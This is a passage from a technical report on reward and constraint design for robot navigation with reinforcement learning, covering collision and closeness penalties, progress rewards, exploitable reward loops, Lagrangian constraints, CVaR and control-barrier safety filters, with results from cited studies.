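Multiplying the collision penalty by 25 had almost no effect. Multiplying it by 50 helped somewhat, but only two of the ten arms trained that way kept a safe success rate above 50% with the thickest pillars. All 30 arms trained with the closeness penalty did so. This is strong evidence that, for this task, a larger collision penalty is a poor substitute for penalising closeness, although an even larger one might have worked better.

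The arm couldn't sense the pillars, so it followed the same path however thick they were, and its clearance fell from 47.9 mm to 22.9 mm as their radius increased. Sensing the pillars didn't help without the closeness penalty, as arms that received their positions and sizes still collided in 13.5% of episodes at the training radius and 83.1% at the largest.

The closeness penalty also signalled danger before contact, which sped up learning. Collisions stopped permanently after a median of 15,000 training steps with the penalty, compared with 127,500 without it.

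The closeness penalty also made the arm's path 19% longer, and in nearly 6% of attempts at the training radius the arm neither collided nor reached the goal. When Hao doubled the penalty's weight, three arms in ten never learned to reach the goal. A clearance reward therefore reduces grazing but makes the robot more likely to stay away from its goal, especially where the only way through is narrow.

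### Paying only for a new closest distance

If a reward for progress subtracts nothing for retreat, the robot can collect it repeatedly by moving back and forth. *GLST*, the navigation system for a four-legged robot, prevents this by rewarding the robot only when it gets closer to the goal than it has been since receiving that goal. A robot that has come within 3 m, retreats to 5 m and returns to 3 m earns nothing for the return. Its total progress reward can't exceed the amount for covering the starting distance once, however often it moves back and forth.

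Potential-based shaping also makes laps worthless, but unlike the closest-distance rule, it subtracts reward for every retreat. Take the robot from the previous section that stands 2 m from its goal behind a wall, with the only opening 5 m to the left. With a straight-line potential, it loses reward all the way to the opening. With the closest-distance rule, it loses nothing, but it also earns nothing for the first 8.4 m, until it is within 2 m of the goal again, so the reward doesn't guide it to the opening.

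Rewarding new progress can also lead the robot into dead ends. Suppose a robot is 8 m from the goal at a fork, moves 1 m per step and earns 1 for each metre of new progress. The left branch gets within 3 m of the goal after five steps, then ends at a wall. The right branch reaches the goal after 20 steps but brings the robot closer than 8 m only on the last eight. A robot that tries the left branch first wastes ten steps. It earns the same total progress reward but collects five metres' worth in the first five steps. At γ = 0.99, getting this reward early outweighs reaching the goal later whenever the goal reward is less than about 4, so the best policy visits the dead end first, even if the robot knows the map.

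A penalty for each step can correct this. With a goal reward of 2, a penalty of about 0.02 per step makes the ten wasted steps not worth taking. *GLST* includes such a penalty and describes it as a partial remedy. According to the paper, the robot may still collect nearby progress rewards when its sensors already suggest that the direction is poor, because later rewards are uncertain and discounted.

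Its results are consistent with that weakness. When the robot had to reach five goals in a row, 10.1% of runs timed out in mazes and 1.2% among scattered pillars, even though the maze routes were shorter. *GLST* attributes most timeouts to poor route choices by a robot that sees only its surroundings. However, mazes are harder for any robot, and *GLST* does not test the same system with a different progress reward. Luo and Cai's method removes the incentive to enter dead ends by measuring progress along a mapped route.

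The closest distance so far also becomes part of the state, because it determines what the robot will earn next. A robot without memory can earn a reward the first time it reaches a place and nothing the second time, with no way to predict which it will get. *GLST* gives its robot a memory of where it has been, but a designer who copies the reward without the memory could make learning harder.

*GLST* adds a task reward based on how close the robot is to the goal, given during the last seconds of the episode and at random moments before that. With a reward only at the end, ANYmal learned to wait and then sprint, as described earlier. The random rewards give the robot a reason to approach sooner, but it can also collect them by staying near the goal without entering. If 1% of steps give a reward of 1 for being right beside the goal, hovering there has an expected discounted return of about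 1 at γ = 0.99, so the bonus for arriving has to be larger than that.

### Rewarding movement

An earlier section showed that if a robot earns b per step for moving, finishing is worthwhile only if b/(1 − γ) is less than G. The example there assumed that the car-like robot in *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* could earn 2 per step by driving back and forth. Under the paper's figures, it could earn more than 4, which brings b/(1 − γ) close to G, though still below it.

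The reward includes the absolute values of the driving speed and turning speed. The driving speed is at most 1. At that speed and full steering lock, the turning speed is tan(0.645)/0.21, or about 3.58, where 0.645 is the largest steering angle in radians and 0.21 is the distance between the axles in metres. A robot driving this way can therefore earn b = 4.58 per step. The separate reward for moving towards the exit sums to zero over a complete loop.

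With the paper's γ of 0.99, b/(1 − γ) is 458, just below the goal reward of 500. If γ were above about 0.991, b/(1 − γ) would exceed 500 and the reward would fail the test.

But the condition assumes that the robot earns as much per step on the way to the goal as it does in the loop. Driving straight at the exit earns at most 2 per step, 1 for speed and 1 for direction, so a straight trip of n steps is worth at most 200 + 300γⁿ. Looping until the 500-step limit is worth about 455, which is more than a straight trip of over 16 steps.

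Real escapes earn more than 2 per step because they involve a lot of turning. The trained robot's successful escapes took 68 steps on average. To beat the loop, an escape of that length has to earn more than about 4.1 per step on the way out, which is close to the maximum for the loop. A slower, more careful escape would earn less than staying in the loop.

The loop doesn't need much room either. At full speed the robot moves 10 cm per step, so it can rock 10 cm forwards and 10 cm back along the same arc with the steering at full lock. A penalty of 100 for a minor collision amounts to only about 22 steps of rocking.

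There is no sign that the robot learned this loop in training. It escaped from 72% of unfamiliar dead ends, compared with 37% for the best of three conventional planners, and the paper attributes the robot's failures to committing too early to a turning direction and to escapes that need many reversals. But a designer could easily remove the incentive by dropping the reward for turning. Rocking would then earn at most 1 per step, or about 100 in total, while an escape would be worth about 250 even if it earned nothing on the way.

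### Simple and heavily shaped rewards at scale

Since each extra term can introduce a loophole of this kind, it may be better to use very few. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, tested this idea in the CARLA driving simulator. They started from Roach, a learned driving system whose reward adds up separate terms for the right speed, position and orientation. Hand-written rules decide what counts as right. Their own reward for each step is

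reward = percentage of the route completed on this step × penalty factors

A complete route is worth 100. Minor offences, such as speeding, multiply the reward for that step by a factor between 0 and 1. Colliding or running a red light ends the episode and subtracts 1.

Almost all of the deterrent against crashing comes from ending the episode. This works because the car never loses reward for driving, so V, the value of the reward it could still collect, can't be negative while it drives. Early in training, the car therefore has nothing to gain by crashing, unlike Hao's arm, and risks little by setting out. The total reward is also finite, so the car can't keep collecting more by looping.

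This reward would fail the audit by Knox and colleagues, because a car that crashes halfway scores 49 and one that stays parked scores 0. If something blocks the road halfway and waiting earns nothing more, squeezing past gives a higher expected score at any collision risk below 50/51, or about 98%. A collision also loses the car fewer points near the end of the route, only about 6 with 5% left to drive. Like the lenient self-play reward discussed earlier, this reward relies on the car nearly always having a safe way to finish.

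Jaeger and colleagues used PPO to train policies on both rewards and varied the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps averaged in each update. The table gives the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. It shows the mean and standard deviation across five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (many terms) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
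| CaRL (route completion) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The detailed reward worked better with small batches, as expected if its extra terms guide an untrained policy. With large batches its performance collapsed, and on many routes the cars didn't drive at all, because standing still already scored well on position and orientation. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that noise in the updates can knock the policy out of a mediocre solution, and that larger batches remove this noise.

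They also found a loop in the Roach reward. A car earns the full speed reward for standing still at a red light, and lights in CARLA stay red much longer than they stay green. Some cars learned to wait through the green light for the next red one. In many training runs the cars eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed down as they approached green lights.

With each reward at its better batch size, the scores were 38 and 34, a difference well within the variation between runs, so the simple reward was not clearly better with this amount of training. Its advantage is that it works with large batches, which allow many simulators to run in parallel. When Jaeger and colleagues used 300 million steps of experience and batches of 16,384, the driving score rose from 31 to 64. They report a lead of 42 points over Roach, but Roach was trained on far less data and with its original settings,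 so much of that lead comes from scale.

The larger system hit about a seventh as many vehicles as Roach. A planner with hand-written rules still did better, with a driving score of 73 and half as many vehicle collisions, though it had advance information about the test scenarios. The simulator also gave all these systems the exact positions of other road users, information no real car has.

Jaeger and colleagues made one change to adapt the reward to nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic. They added a small bonus for every step the car survives, because nuPlan episodes last 15 seconds even if the car has finished its route, and a car that has finished would otherwise lose no reward by crashing. Such a bonus can keep a robot from finishing when arrival ends the episode, but in nuPlan the car still receives it after finishing. The resulting policy scored about 91 out of 100 both with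 traffic that reacts to the car and with traffic that doesn't, compared with 83 and 90 respectively for the best earlier learned planner.

Under this "simple" reward, the car is rewarded for every metre of its route, not only for success, so the reward resembles the closest-distance rule with distance measured along a known path. This is probably why it works without other guidance. Jaeger and colleagues also warn that learning algorithms that rely more on bootstrapping than PPO may work poorly with it, though they did not test this.

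*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that GIGAFLOW, a driving system trained by large-scale self-play, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting both collisions and leaving the road. The self-play cars of Cornelisse and colleagues drove roughly 25 km between collisions, though in different traffic and with much closer encounters. The GIGAFLOW figure comes from a whole training system, not a comparison of two rewards, so it can't show that a simple reward was responsible for the low incident rate. According to *TerraZero* (2026), GIGAFLOW trained only on artificial maps, with cars that all handled alike.

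*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* tried to reproduce the approach with other software and did not reach the same performance. *SPACeR* (2025) also warns that cars trained only to maximise reward among copies of themselves may drive in ways that people don't expect and so fail to coordinate with them. A policy can avoid collisions for millions of kilometres because every other car follows the same unwritten conventions, but human drivers may not follow them.

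## Limiting collision risk outside the reward sum

A collision penalty makes collisions expensive, but it doesn't state how many are acceptable. The robot's collision rate is whatever earns the most at that penalty. A designer can instead fix the acceptable rate and look for the best policy that stays within it:

maximise the expected task return, subject to P(collision) ≤ δ

The task return includes the goal reward and any step cost, but no collision penalty. The limit δ on collision probability might be one trip in 100. If each trip scores 1 when it includes a collision and 0 otherwise, the average score is the collision probability. *A Multimodal Stochastic Planning Approach for Navigation and Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) writes its limit in this form. Researchers call such a score a *cost*, and the software keeps it separate from the reward.

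An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies, one with a return of 90 and a cost of 12, the other with a return of 70 and a cost of 5. If the cost may not exceed 8, only the second is allowed, although ordinary reinforcement learning would choose the first.

### The Lagrangian method

The most common algorithm for such problems, according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), is the Lagrangian method. It gives collisions a weight λ, called the *multiplier*, and adjusts that weight during training. Each round has three steps:

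1. The robot makes a batch of trips, and the software records the share that included a collision.
2. The learning algorithm changes the policy to increase task return − λ × (collision probability − δ).
3. The software adds η × (recorded share − δ) to λ, where η is a step size, and sets λ to zero if the result is negative.

The multiplier therefore rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while it is below it.

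Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for arriving and can choose between two routes. The shortcut ends in a collision on 5% of trips, so its average task return is 0.95. The detour is safe but slower, and discounting reduces its return to 0.8. The limit δ is 1% and η is 1.

At first λ is zero and the robot takes the shortcut. Each batch adds 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 to λ. After 75 batches λ reaches 3, and the shortcut's score, 0.95 − 0.05λ, equals the detour's. One more batch on the shortcut raises λ to 3.04, and the robot switches to the detour. The detour has no collisions, so λ falls by 0.01 per batch and returns to 3 after four batches. From then on the robot spends one batch in five on the shortcut, and its average collision rate is exactly 1%.

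The best permitted policy in this example mixes the two routes. Taking the shortcut on a random fifth of trips gives an average return of 0.83, compared with 0.8 for always taking the detour. But if training stops while the robot is using the shortcut, the designer saves a policy with a 5% collision rate. The swings should be smaller for a robot that can vary its risk gradually, for instance by passing people at a slightly greater distance.

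The step sizes in the update rule for λ have to match the collision limit. For one experiment, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) used a simpler rule that raises λ by 0.01 after an episode that violates the constraint and lowers it by 0.01 otherwise. With equal steps, λ falls whenever fewer than half of the episodes violate the constraint. To hold collisions to 1%, the upward step has to be 99 times the downward one, as in step 3.

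A limit of zero causes a different problem, because λ can then never fall. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a limit and caps λ. If occasional collisions continue, λ rises to the cap and stays there, and the method then applies a fixed collision penalty chosen by the designer.

### What a limit adds to a penalty

At any moment, λ works like a collision penalty. If we ignore discounting and a trip can include only one collision, subtracting λ times the collision probability is the same as subtracting λ for each collision. The term λδ is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the choice of policy.

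The designer sets a limit on the collision rate, and training finds the penalty weight λ that meets it. If the designer raises the goal reward tenfold and leaves a fixed penalty unchanged, the robot takes more risks. With a 1% limit, λ instead rises until the collision rate is back at 1%. The same happens if a new step cost makes the shortcut more attractive.

The weight λ can also be far smaller than the penalties calculated earlier. A penalty of 9,999 times the goal reward was needed to make the robot refuse any attempt with a collision risk above one in 10,000, even if it had no safer route. In the two-route example, λ settles near 3 for any positive limit below 5%, because 3 is enough to make the detour as good as the shortcut. The weight has to change only the choices that the robot faces, and a smaller weight can make returns much less noisy.

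Checking a strict limit is still slow. To be 95% confident that the collision rate is below one in 10,000 trips, a designer would need about 30,000 trips without a collision.

Many implementations also estimate collision risk separately from reward. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) describes two ways to do this. One measures the failure rate over recently finished episodes and uses it to adjust λ. The other trains a second network to estimate the probability of failure and averages its estimates over new starting positions.

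*Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared constrained training with training on reward alone. Two legged robots had to carry a load together through a narrow gate in 30 runs from random starting positions. The constrained methods had significantly lower collision probabilities, but according to the paper, too much emphasis on safety leads to over-cautious policies that perform the task worse.

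### Obeying the limit by standing still

A robot that never moves satisfies every collision limit, so the task reward must still make finishing worth more than waiting. A limit also does not prevent loops that earn reward, since the robot shuttling a metre from its goal never hits anything. It does discourage deliberate crashing, because if crashing at once is the best policy under the task reward, λ rises until it no longer is.

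Under the multiplier λ, as under a fixed penalty, the earlier beginner that collides on 40% of its trips does better by standing still once λ exceeds 1.5. But a robot that stands still has no collisions, so λ falls until driving is worthwhile again, whereas a fixed penalty would stay the same.

Such chances are rare if the limit is strict. With δ at 1% and η at 1, one batch of driving raises λ by 0.39 and one batch of standing still lowers it by 0.01, so the robot drives in about one batch out of 40. With δ at 20%, it would drive in half the batches. This suggests starting with a loose limit and tightening it as the driving improves. The calculation assumes the robot changes its behaviour as soon as the scores change, but a network that has settled on standing still may no longer try anything else.

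Even the best driving can exceed the collision risk limit δ. If its collision risk is 2% and δ is 1%, the best permitted policy is to set out on half of the trips and stay put on the others. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* gives the extreme case, in which forbidden areas block the whole path and the best achievable rate of safe arrivals is zero.

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* instead limits the probability of failing to reach the goal, so a policy that stands still would violate the limit. However, this limit treats a crash and a timeout as equally bad, so it encourages last-minute risks, as equal penalties do. Separate limits on collisions and timeouts would avoid this.

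### Limits that hold only on average

Suppose nine trips in ten run through empty corridors, and the tenth passes a busy doorway where the robot hits someone 10% of the time. The overall collision rate is 1%, so the robot meets the limit even though it is dangerous at the doorway. If it later passes the doorway on every trip, its collision rate rises to 10% with no change in the policy. A designer who knows about the doorway can give that location its own limit and multiplier.

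The limit doesn't hold throughout training either. In the two-route example, the robot had a 5% collision rate for the first 75 batches, which is harmless in simulation but not on a real robot. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) proves, for its own method and under its assumptions, that once λ is above a certain level, λ can rise by only a vanishing amount before the policy meets the limit. This suggests that the policy will meet the limit by the end of training, but it doesn't rule out violations before then.

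The effect of a collision limit also depends on its unit of measurement. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* averages contacts over all the steps of an episode. Its limit is zero, so the choice of unit makes little difference there. But a limit of 1% on the same measure would allow one step of contact in every 100-step episode, so the robot could hit something on every trip.

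### Judging a policy by its worst outcomes

The expected return weights a rare disaster only by its probability. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) instead averages the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.1 it is the mean of the worst tenth, and at α = 1 it is the expected return.

Suppose now that a collision on the shortcut returns −1. The shortcut then returns 1 with probability 0.95 and −1 with probability 0.05, so its mean is 0.9. Half of the worst 10% of shortcut trips end in a collision and the other half arrive, so these trips average 0. The detour always returns 0.8.

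| Worst fraction α | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary mean) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | −1 | 0.8 |

A robot that maximises CVaR takes the detour whenever α is below 0.5.

For a trip that can end in only two ways, CVaR in effect divides the collision probability by α. At α = 0.1, a 5% risk counts as 50%. The break-even collision risk therefore falls from p* to αp*, if p* is below 1. With a goal reward of 1, a collision penalty of 9 and no step cost, setting α to 0.1 lowers the break-even risk from 10% to 1%. Raising the penalty to 99 instead would have the same effect.

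CVaR makes the robot more cautious, but it doesn't set an acceptable level of collision risk, because the resulting risk still depends on G, C and the step cost. It also makes standing still more attractive early in training, for the same reason that a larger penalty does.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) combines the two ideas by using a multiplier to limit the CVaR of the cost. In its navigation task, the cost at each step is either 0 or 1, and according to the paper, this sparse penalty signal makes learning harder. If the total cost of a trip is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, limiting the CVaR to δ is the same as limiting the collision probability to αδ. The combination is more useful when costs vary, for example with the number or severity of impacts.

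### A robot with an adjustable level of caution

*Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Choi, Dance and colleagues, 2021) is an early navigation example. Its policy takes α as an input, so a user can make the robot more or less cautious without retraining. The method uses *distributional* reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole spread of possible returns instead of only the mean.

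Choi and colleagues trained a simulated robot in 500 environments and tested it for ten episodes in each of 50 new ones. The robot received 10 for reaching its goal, −10 for a collision and −0.02 per step, with further rewards for moving towards waypoints. Each episode lasted 1000 steps, and the robot got a new goal each time it reached one. It had either a narrow view ahead or sparse readings all around.

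The table compares it with an ordinary policy and with one whose collision penalty could be adjusted.

| Policy | Collisions per episode, narrow view | Total reward, narrow view | Collisions per episode, sparse readings | Total reward, sparse readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.76 | 477 | 1.62 | 492 |
| Adjustable penalty, set to 10 | 1.60 | 494 | 1.23 | 491 |
| Adjustable penalty, set to 20 | 1.58 | 488 | 0.81 | 506 |
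| Adjustable caution, α = 1 | 1.15 | 459 | 0.55 | 505 |
| Adjustable caution, α = 0.5 | 0.59 | 451 | 0.29 | 512 |
| Adjustable caution, α = 0.25 | 0.67 | 404 | 0.19 | 488 |

Choi and colleagues suggest that their approach can work better than raising the collision penalty, but their comparison changed the learning method as well as the objective. With sparse readings, collisions fell from 1.62 to 0.55 per episode at α = 1, which is the ordinary mean and adds no caution. Adding caution reduced them further to 0.19. They also only doubled the penalty, a small change compared with the penalties that human safety standards imply.

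With the narrow view, the most cautious setting shown had slightly more collisions than α = 0.5 and a much lower reward, possibly because the episodes with the worst returns aren't necessarily those with collisions. A typical episode had a return of about 500, so one collision reduced it by about 2%. An episode where the robot got stuck could easily score worse than one where it hit something.

The team also sent a real robot through an office, 53.7 m in each direction. The ordinary policy had five collisions in the two runs, and each of the others had at most one. A separate policy trained only for α = 0.25 had no collisions but took 269 seconds, compared with 218 for one trained for α = 0.75. Naver Labs' *Risk-Sensitive Robot Navigation* (2021), the company's own account of the work, reports that the robot wavered from side to side whenever it approached an obstacle under the slower policy.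 It describes the collision rates in simulation as disappointing and attributes them partly to the sparse, low-cost sensors.

*Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) applied CVaR to a separate cost for safety violations. A simulated car had to visit as many goals as possible in 1000 steps among ten obstacles and ten restricted areas. Over 100 test episodes, it reached 448 goals with CVaR, 329 with the average cost instead, and 239 with neither.

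These results show better performance but not clearly greater safety. The paper claims fewer collisions but doesn't report a collision rate. The average violation cost was 0.05 with CVaR, 0.06 with the average cost and 0.05 with neither. The 100% "success rate" is relative to the best method, so it doesn't mean that every trip succeeded. Results were also identical whether CVaR used the worst tenth or the worst twentieth, so the experiment gives no evidence that the degree of caution mattered.

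### Replacing unsafe actions

All the methods so far influence what the policy learns. A *safety filter* instead checks each action just before the robot carries it out and replaces any unsafe action, usually with the closest safe one.

Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a score h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. An exercise in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lets h fall by at most 20% per step. If h is the distance to a wall and the robot is 0.5 m away, it must be at least 0.4 m away after one step and at least 0.32 m away after two, so it can approach the wall but never reach it.

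The filter works only if the robot can brake as hard as it does in the filter's model. A robot moving at speed v with maximum braking a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is 2 m at 2 m/s with braking of 1 m/s². If the model uses 2 m/s² instead, the filter lets the robot start braking 1 m from the wall, and the robot hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s.

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that many papers claim a safety guarantee without checking that a safe action always exists within the robot's physical limits. Kim ran 100 simulated trials per setting, each among ten fixed obstacles. Robots that could stop instantly never collided, even with a simple check that the next position was free. Robots with momentum collided in 87% to 93% of trials when they used a similar check a short way ahead. With a barrier function, they never collided under cautious settings,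 but collided in 50% to 82% of trials under the most aggressive ones.

Kim notes that cautious settings can keep a robot from moving near obstacles even when it is safe to do so.

The filter also needs a correct model of the obstacles. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tested filters on obstacles of unfamiliar sizes. The success rates of its learned filters fell by at most two percentage points, while the success rate of another filter, ECBF, fell to 45%.

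### What filters cost in freezing and detours

*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant test because one of its policies was trained with the kind of reward discussed throughout this report: a goal reward, a collision penalty, a step cost and potential-based shaping. The robot saw its surroundings only through a camera and had 50 seconds to reach its goal while a person walked about. The team first built a filter that used exact positions in simulation. They then trained a network to reproduce the filter's corrections, using three recent camera images, the robot's speed and the proposed action as inputs.

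Kim's second experiment used a policy for navigating crowds, with a reward similar to that of Chen and colleagues. It consisted of 500 episodes with 20 moving obstacles. In *OASIS*, Hajizadeh, Pourrafi Arabani and colleagues (2026) put barrier functions inside a controller that plans the robot's movements towards intermediate goals chosen by a learned policy. They ran 100 episodes in each of five simulated scenes. The table gives the results with and without the barrier functions.

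| Test | Barrier functions | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues, simulation, 300 trials | no | 49.7% | 50.3% | 0% |
| | yes | 78.0% | 14.7% | 7.3% |
| Yoo and colleagues, real robot, 30 trials | no | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| | yes | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Kim, 500 episodes | no | 80.6% | 19.4% | 0% |
| | yes | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Hajizadeh and colleagues, 500 episodes | no | 68.8% | 30.8% | 0.4% |
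| | yes | 77.4% | 19.2% | 3.4% |

In the simulations by Yoo and colleagues, the filter reduced collisions by 36 percentage points. Successful trips replaced about four-fifths of the avoided collisions, and timeouts replaced the rest. In the library, 17% of filtered trips timed out, compared with 2% or 3% in the other two scenes. The filter has to be trained in a digital copy of each building, so we can't infer from these results how it would perform in a new one.

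Yoo and colleagues also tested their filter without the extra margin it keeps in case the person changes speed or direction. Averaged over three policies, removing the margin raised collisions with the person from 10.8% to 15.3% and lowered timeouts from 12.1% to 9.2%. The success rate hardly changed, so the margin mostly led to timeouts, and a few collisions with fixed obstacles, in place of collisions with the person.

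Hajizadeh and colleagues' comparison probably overstates the benefit of the barrier functions somewhat, because they chose the best of three training runs for the full system and apparently had only one run without barriers. Successful trips averaged 10.0 seconds with the full system and 9.2 seconds without barriers. A controller with barriers that headed straight for the final goal averaged 6.7 seconds but collided in 31.2% of episodes. The learned intermediate goals therefore seem to account for most of the detours, though the averages cover different sets of successful trips.

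None of these systems eliminated collisions. In Kim's experiment, the robot could change its velocity directly, but when several people approached at once, it could have no action that satisfied every constraint. The controller in *OASIS* failed to find an acceptable solution in 3.9% of its attempts. It then tried a simpler plan and braked if that failed too. Braking doesn't help if a moving obstacle is about to hit the robot.

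A filter can also cause a robot to get stuck. If the goal lies directly behind a round pillar and the policy always steers straight at the goal, the filter removes all of the robot's movement at the pillar's edge, so the robot stands still. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that, for simple linear controllers, no filter of this kind can remove every such resting point. Before training, robots starting anywhere in a region got stuck at one. Training the controller together with the filter made the resting point unstable, so a slight push to either side would free the robot, and all the test runs reached the goal.

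The strictest settings can stop a robot almost entirely. In *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026), the strictest setting corrected 90.8% of the planner's steps, and only 46.8% of plans reached the goal without a collision. A looser setting corrected 37.9% of steps, and 75.6% of plans succeeded. Loosening it further let more plans reach the goal but caused more collisions.

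If a filter blocks every dangerous action during training, the policy never collides and gets little training signal to avoid collisions. *CBF-RL* (2025) found that policies trained only behind a filter performed markedly worse when it was removed. Policies trained with both a filter and a penalty for proposing unsafe actions could still reach the goal without the filter.
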